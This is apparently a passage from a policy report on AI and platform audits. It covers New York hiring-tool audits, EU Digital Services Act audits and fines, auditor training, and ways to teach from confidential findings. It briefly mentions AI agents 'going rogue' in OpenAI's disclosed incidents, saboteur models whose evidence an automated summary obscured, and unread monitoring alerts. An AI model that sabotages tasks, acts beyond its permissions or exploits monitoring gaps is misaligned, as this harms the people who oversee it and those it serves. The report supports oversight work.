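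This result concerns the city's reviewers, not the bias auditors. The reviewers were checking whether companies had complied with the law, and many breaches can be found without statistics. For example, the law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86 per cent of their audits.

The Comptroller mainly blamed procedure. The department's reviewers didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both. Training in the workbook might have helped, and so might a manager who made sure reviewers used it.

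Nobody in these studies retested a hiring tool after its audit, so the studies don show how many biased tools auditors passed. Europe's audits of large online platforms allow a closer comparison, because a regulator examines some of the same obligations that auditors do.

### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visit each month. The EU designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in August 2026. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess the risks their services create and undergo independent audits. The European Commission can also investigate them and issue a preliminary finding, followed by a final decision that can include a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

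Overall audit opinions are nearly useless for the comparison because almost every platform receives a negative one. In 2024, all 19 audit reports except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to the magazine Compact (2026). In 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports received negative opinions. Yet KPMG (2026), which does some of these audits, found that 6 per cent of opinions were negative in the second year, down from 11 per cent in the first.

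The figures are consistent because each audit covers many obligations. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). A negative overall opinion would not mean that AliExpress's auditor had warned of those failures.

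Opinions on single obligations are more useful, but auditors test the same obligation in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. At YouTube, EY reported that it had validated how the platform separates minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figures. At Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age that users state, so a 12-year-old who enters a birth year of 1990 would count as an adult.

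KPMG was more candid about TikTok, reporting that it could not get enough evidence to assess every change to the recommender system, the software that chooses which videos people see. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors tended to give negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, but gave positive ones to claims with no supporting statistics. Ranking auditors by how many obligations they passed might therefore put the most honest one last. The researchers had only the public versions of four reports, without the confidential annexes, so EY may have done tests that they couldn't see.

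Outsiders sometimes find faults simply by using a platform. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only reads the documentation and interviews staff could easily miss this. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that most of the auditing firms have experience mainly in financial and sustainability assurance, so it is reasonable to suspect that their auditors lack the skill to find such faults, though a financial auditor could learn to set up test accounts.

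New methods also introduce new mistakes. Solarova and colleagues propose running automated accounts for 20 days, some with ages from 14 to 17 and others from 18 to 25. If the minors don't see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors. But with only a few accounts, the test could miss a real difference, and the auditor would accuse a platform that had obeyed the rule. Auditors need training in statistics as well as in setting up accounts.

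### Where the Commission has acted

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA to X in December 2025, over deceptive blue checkmarks, the public repository of advertisements, and researchers' access to public data (EU Reporter). FTI Consulting (2024) had audited X for the year to 23 August 2024. The audit's conclusions became part of the dispute over the repository, and the European Commission (2026) addresses them in a separate section of its decision. Outsiders can test a public repository by searching it for advertisements they have seen, so an auditor that missed faults in it could hardly blame poor access.

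FTI also criticised X's risk assessment, which the Commission was already investigating. It had "not seen evidence" that X had assessed its risks in a robust and effective way. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* contrasts this with the Big Four accounting firms, which tended to skip obligations under investigation. The December 2025 fine did not cover risk assessment, so it doesn't show whether FTI's criticism was correct.

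On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, so auditors had several opportunities to raise it. But the Commission had opened its case in April 2024, during the first audit period, and a Big Four firm following the usual practice would have given no opinion on these obligations. Comparing the audits with the Commission's finding therefore reveals very little. Meta can still contest the finding.

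KPMG also gave a "disclaimer of opinion" on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, meaning that it reached no conclusion, because the Commission's proceedings were under way. By 2026, children's safety and addictive design were prominent in DSA enforcement, as Sarah K (2026) describes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. An auditor may reasonably hesitate to prejudge a regulator, and a platform under investigation has reason to hand over less. However, FTI's report suggests that auditors had a choice. They reached no conclusion because they had chosen a narrow scope, perhaps partly to avoid trouble with clients.

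X changed auditors after FTI's critical report, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). Its new auditor was BDO (2025). X also changed its description of the audit's scope from "all the obligations" in the relevant article (X, *Audit Implementation Report*, 2024) to "all applicable and auditable obligations" (X, 2025), which leaves room to declare an obligation impossible to audit. X may have switched auditors for a reason other than the criticism, such as price, but other auditors could still see that the firm that criticised X had lost the work.

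### If a certified company has an incident

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to compare with a later failure, because it covers the management system and not the software's accuracy. Suppose the certified X-ray company's software misses tumours in several children. The failure might involve a product outside the certificate's scope or a version released after the last audit. Any nonconformity about testing on children would be confidential, so the public couldn't tell whether the auditor missed the fault or reported it and the company failed to fix it.

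Audits can also miss failures that arise between a system's parts, as when hospital computers shrink X-ray images. Davis and colleagues give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed inadequate review of updated control software and a lack of pilot training in handling its errors. They cite a survey of responsible-AI measures in which 57 per cent targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. An audit that covers the whole company may still rely on evidence about only one part of the product.

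### How much better training could have changed

None of these studies compares auditors with different training, so the judgement on each gap in the table's last column is based on what a better-trained person could have done in the same position.

| Gap | Most likely main cause | Could training have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Median score hides bias among the top scorers | Scope set by law | A little: the auditor could add a second calculation |
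| Unknown race or sex | Access | Partly: the auditor could report a range |
| Random scores and wrong selection rates | Skill | Yes |
| Employers withhold unfavourable audits | Disclosure, after the auditor found the problem | No |
| Auditor accepts the age that users state | Vague law, perhaps skill | Partly |
| False explanations for TikTok videos | Skill, in choosing a method | Yes, if the contract allowed test accounts |
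| No opinion on obligations under investigation | Scope chosen by auditors, perhaps dependence | Very little |

Training is the obvious remedy for only a minority of these gaps. A longer course would not give a New York auditor the vendor's data, or protect a firm that criticises its client from losing the contract. But a course can teach auditors who run into such limits to write down what they could not establish, as KPMG did for TikTok's recommender system, and to refuse random numbers as evidence about a real hiring tool.

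When a frontier model fails in a way that its evaluators missed, readers often can't tell whether the evaluators needed better training, more access or a different funder, because evaluation reports contain little information about them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 0 for no information on a topic to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Twelve reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

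## Ways to teach from real findings without exposing the client

A certification body that has audited AI companies for several years has a store of real nonconformities, but most newcomers learn from invented ones. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance firms rely on training AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Real findings therefore mostly reach people who already work at the firms that hold them. The table compares six ways to share them more widely.

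| Channel | Who supplies the material | What they remove | Who can read it | What a learner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised case digest | Audit firm or regulator | Names, dates and rare details | Anyone | The original documents |
| Delayed release | Audit firm, with the client's consent | Whatever is still secret | Anyone | Up-to-date technology |
| Secure reading room | Audit firm or AI developer | Little | Vetted people who sign an agreement | Copies, and the freedom to discuss the case |
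| Secondment or joint team | The client being audited | Whatever the client withholds from the audit | Members of the team | Variety, since each audit covers one client |
| Supervisory body | Inspectors who read audit files | Client names | Anyone | The detail of each audit |
| Confidential reporting | Individual auditors | Anything that identifies a person or company | Anyone | Confirmation that the account is right |

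### Anonymising one finding

Suppose an auditor at the X-ray company compares the latest impact assessment with the release it describes. The release extended the software to children, but the assessment repeats an old paragraph about adults. The complaints log contains three reports of missed tumours, all from one children's hospital. The head of testing blamed the hospital's scanner, and nobody checked. A digest writer has to decide what to do with each detail.

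| Detail in the file | Could it identify the client? | What it teaches | Wording in the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, city and audit date | Yes, at once | Nothing | None |
| Version number | Yes, if the company announced the release | The assessment was older than the change | "A new release" |
| Chest X-rays | Probably, in a small market | Little | "Medical images" |
| Extension to children | Yes, if only one company did this | The assessment didn't fit the new patients | "A group of patients that earlier versions excluded" |
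| Repeated paragraph | Hardly | What the fault looked like on the page | "The text matched the previous assessment" |
| Three complaints from a children's hospital | Yes, to the hospital's staff | How to connect a document with possible harm | "Several complaints from one customer" |
| The scanner explanation | Yes, to people at the meeting | A plausible answer can end an inquiry too early | "A manager blamed the customer's equipment" |

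Even after the company's name is deleted, the remaining details can identify it in combination. In a country with 60 certified AI companies, for example, 12 might make medical software, four of those might make software that reads X-rays, and only one of the four might have extended its product to children. A reader who knows all three facts can identify the company, though each fact looks harmless alone. With the digest's vaguer wording, perhaps three companies would still fit. A curious reader can narrow the search using the scopes on companies' certificates.

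The writer could hide the client better by moving the case to another industry. In a hiring version, the software was built for graduates, and the company extended it to apprentices without updating the assessment. But rejected apprentices rarely know that software misjudged them, so the complaints log would probably be empty, and the case would lose the clue that should have sent the auditor back to the assessment.

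A digest also tends to give away the answer. A student who reads "The assessment covered the wrong patients" learns the finding but doesn't practise noticing the mismatch. A better digest would start with a rebuilt set of documents, including some with no problems, and then explain the finding. It would also record what the auditor asked for and which explanations turned out to be wrong. This takes much longer to write than a one-page summary, and each extra document increases the risk of exposing the client.

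The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has published something close to a digest. It audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, and in November 2024 it issued recommendations with case studies and examples of good practice, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A regulator that has audited several companies can choose a fault that more than one of them had, which makes the case harder to trace to any one of them.

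### Waiting, or reading behind a locked door

Some findings become safer to share over time. A description of how to bypass a chatbot's safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the models that shared it. The source of a company's training data may stay valuable for longer. A certification body could ask clients, when they sign the contract, to let it release selected findings after three years. It would have to select them before destroying the files, which it may do after about six years.

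Waiting to teach from a finding works better when the finding is about an organisation than when it is about a model. A copied impact assessment from 2023 can still teach an auditor to compare documents with releases, but a test of a 2023 chatbot is much less useful for learning how to examine a team of AI agents in 2026. Waiting also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because former employees and customers may recognise the case years later.

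A secure reading room lets people see recent material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest running background checks on auditors who handle the most sensitive information and dividing that information among several of them. The same precautions could apply to trainees, although someone who sees only part of a file can't learn how the whole fits together. A supervised trainee could search a real file, write up a finding and discuss it with a tutor, then leave all notes in the room.

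The room could also be a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can analyse data or test a model without copying it. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers have used this approach on a small language model, but that it must become much more efficient before it will work for frontier models. Old audit files should be easier to handle because they are mostly documents.

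Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or paraphrase secret material to remove sensitive details. This would take little work, but a summary can leave out the one odd sentence a trainee needed to notice. Petri's summaries had the same weakness and obscured evidence against two of three saboteurs. Someone with access to the original would have to check that the summary kept the clue.

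### Joint teams and a ladder of credentials

Few organisations have all the skills that a frontier audit needs. A single audit might require specialists in both biological weapons and information security. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect large professional-services firms and small AI-testing organisations to work together, through subcontracts or consortia. A lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for all of it.

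These teams would also train their members. An accountant could watch a researcher elicit a hidden ability from a model, and the researcher could learn from the accountant why every conclusion needs a record that someone else can follow. Brundage and colleagues list on-the-job learning in such teams and formal courses as ways to relieve the shortage of auditors. They also warn that sharing an audit among several organisations can blur responsibility, make quality uneven and create conflicts of interest.

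One proposal is for the field to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers. The lowest would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their accredited staff and quality controls.

People without accreditation could still join audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. This is probably the most useful part of the scheme for newcomers, because they could see real evidence before qualifying. Brundage and colleagues consider academic researchers, including graduate students, an especially promising source of recruits. Many already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. But a student who only runs tests may never hear the team debate what the results mean, and a student who hopes to work at the audited lab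 has a reason to judge it leniently.

The recommendation lists subjects for the endorsements but doesn't specify a test. If candidates could earn an endorsement by passing a multiple-choice exam, employers would learn little more from it than from today's credentials. Exercises with planted faults would be a natural test for the alignment endorsement.

Secondments give similar experience to one person at a time. An auditor might spend six months at another firm or at a regulator, then return with a better sense of how others work. Labs reportedly want to stop embedded evaluators from working at a rival at the same time, but this would still allow an evaluator to move to the rival later. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that pairs assurance firms with organisations using generative AI. The UK government describes the pilot's purpose as developing norms for testing,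 but a scheme like this could easily reserve places for trainees.

### A body that inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would have final approval of its standards. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. To prevent capture, much of its board would come from outside both the AI and audit industries, and more than one government could appoint members.

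Such a body could read files from many firms and publish the mistakes they have in common, as PCAOB inspection reports do. It might report that nine of 40 audit teams accepted an impact assessment without comparing it with the release. This would not single out any client. Trainees would learn that the mistake was common, but not what each team saw or why it stopped looking.

The body might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a way to inspect quality, and it could give a rough detection rate without anyone planting faults. Suppose the first auditor finds eight faults and the second finds six, with four in common. The first auditor found four of the second's six, which suggests a detection rate of 67 per cent. The estimated total number of faults is

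*N* = *ab* / *m* = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers each auditor found and *m* is the number both found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The method assumes that the second auditor is no more likely to find a fault the first one found than a fault the first one missed. Two auditors who took the same course may miss the same kinds of fault. If both overlooked six more faults that neither had learned to recognise, the true total would be 18 and the first auditor's detection rate only 44 per cent. The second auditor should therefore have a different background. Agreement between auditors, another measure that Brundage and colleagues suggest, has the same weakness, because auditors who miss the same faults still agree with each other.

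Creating a new regulator could take years. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, with public reports at least every quarter. These checks could begin without a new law but would depend on auditors and clients opening their files voluntarily.

### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

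The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. NASA was suitable because it doesn't investigate accidents or punish pilots. Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA an account of something that went wrong.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine accounts of the same event and may phone a reporter for clarification. They remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. Selected reports then go into a public database. NASA also publishes sets of 50 reports on subjects such as crew fatigue and checklist errors, which would suit a course well.

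Pilots also have a personal reason to report. The FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence for a violation if it was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence. They must also have sent the report within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years.

An AI auditor could use a similar system to report a missed fault. For example, an auditor might realise, a month after approving the X-ray company, that they had accepted the wrong assessment. They could then explain what they had looked at and why it had seemed enough. Audit files seldom contain such accounts, because auditors can't record faults they haven't noticed. The Dutch auditors in the earlier study were also reluctant to discuss this sort of mistake.

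The legal protection would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it would impose the penalty itself. An AI auditor may be more afraid of a client's lawsuit or of losing a job, and no single authority can waive both. The contract or a new law would have to permit the report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith audits and safety research that follow good practice. Legislators could add protection for auditors who report their own errors.

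Aviation's experience also shows that collected reports need to be analysed and acted on. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Data already showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there, but the FAA did not analyse it enough or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An investigator told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad (Washington Examiner's *NTSB*). A library of AI audit errors would also need analysts to look for patterns across cases.

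People may also ignore a near miss that doesn't look dangerous. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. A missing signature on an impact assessment looks equally harmless, so a digest should explain what harm could have followed.

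NASA admits that the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented is "unknowable". Madsen and colleagues show that airlines can learn from other companies' failures, but they don't isolate the effect of NASA's reports. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reporting with better training and procedures, but the FAA isn't a neutral judge because it runs or funds many of these programmes.

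### Public incidents as teaching cases

AI developers have begun to report some of their own failures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. Short deadlines help officials respond, but a developer may not yet know the cause when it writes the report.

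Students may see little of the incident reports that states receive. As signed in 2025, California's SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A summary could show which kinds of failure are common, but would probably leave out the sequence of decisions that led to any particular failure.

In September 2026, OpenAI released six individual cases, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first reports under its new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated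 two of the new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These cases are real, recent and free to read, and they can correct a student's idea of what a serious failure looks like. But incident reports describe what the agent did and usually leave out what would be most useful for audit training, which is what the company's records looked like a month earlier, when someone could still have prevented the failure. An auditor would need to know, for example, who had approved the agent's access and whether anyone read the alerts. A student who already knows the outcome will also find the warning signs much easier to spot than an auditor would have.

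A tutor could take a real, published incident and invent the evidence missing from the report. Students might receive access records, alert settings and a week of logs from three invented teams, only one of which later has a failure like the published one. They would have to choose which team to investigate before reading the incident report.

### What the UK has delivered so far

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government chose to build a profession before trying to certify audit methods or accredit every kind of assurance firm. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to judge effects on society as well as technical compliance. It also found no clear and accessible route into the work. The roadmap suggests auditing could be the first speciality to get a professional certificate.

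In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to do this, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. Its founding members include BSI, UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium's work in its initial one-year term includes developing a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, and a list of the information auditors need from clients (BCS).

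According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an event on 28 September, work on all three was under way but the sector still had no agreed competency framework. The consortium doesn't appear to have published a finished version of any of them by early December. That is slow counting from the roadmap, but the consortium was only about six months old.

The work on information access could help auditors get evidence that clients now withhold, but it wouldn't give trainees access to old findings. None of the consortium's five workstreams is specifically about sharing those findings. The consortium could add a model contract clause that lets audit firms use anonymised findings for teaching. A code of ethics could then specify how much identifying detail to remove, so that each trainer wouldn't have to guess.

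### Whether clients would tell auditors less

The UK government reports that firms may refuse to give auditors information because of commercial secrecy, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. A client that expects to become a teaching case has another reason to withhold information.

Teaching from real cases could therefore leave auditors better trained but with less evidence. Suppose clients provide evidence for 90 per cent of their faults and auditors detect 60 per cent of those, which is 54 per cent of all faults. Training on real cases might raise the detection rate to 66 per cent, but auditors would still find fewer faults overall if clients became more cautious and provided evidence for less than about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.

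Aviation gives some reason to think people will report mistakes if their identities are protected. NASA's confidential reporting program for aviation received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity (NASA). But a pilot who reports a mistake may escape a penalty, while an audited company gets no such reward for letting students read about its faults. An audit firm could offer a lower fee in exchange, or a regulator could treat the disclosure as a sign of good faith.

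Rewards also need to be backed by some threat of punishment. In Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, the researcher Russell Mills argues that companies have no incentive to disclose their violations if the regulator removes the threat of fines. *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Mills and Reiss, 2017) uses a case involving Southwest Airlines to show how too much trust can also lead regulators to miss warning signs.

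Accounting has another advantage, which is that a listed company can't avoid an audit just because it dislikes the PCAOB's anonymised reports. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can usually go without one or look for a more discreet certification body. Where certification is voluntary, teaching from real findings will therefore depend more on the client's consent, at least until all certification bodies adopt the same terms. A law that requires audits, as Illinois law will from 2028, can also require publication.

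Anonymity protects frontier AI companies least because there are so few of them. An aviation safety report is one of thousands filed that month, but METR's pilot assessment covered only four companies. Anyone who knew that a finding came from that assessment would have a one in four chance of guessing the company without reading the finding. Pooling cases from several years and countries would help a little. For most frontier findings, asking the company's permission to publish and letting it redact real secrets would be more honest than promising anonymity.

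Published findings can also help attackers, though some are much riskier than others. A working method for getting past a safeguard belongs in the reading room, if trainees need to see it at all. Other findings become safer to share once the problem is fixed. If a developer's monitoring system sent its alerts to a mailbox that nobody opened, that would be very useful for an attacker to know at the time. Once someone has started reading the alerts, the finding is of little use to an attacker, but it may prompt an auditor to ask the next client who reads theirs.
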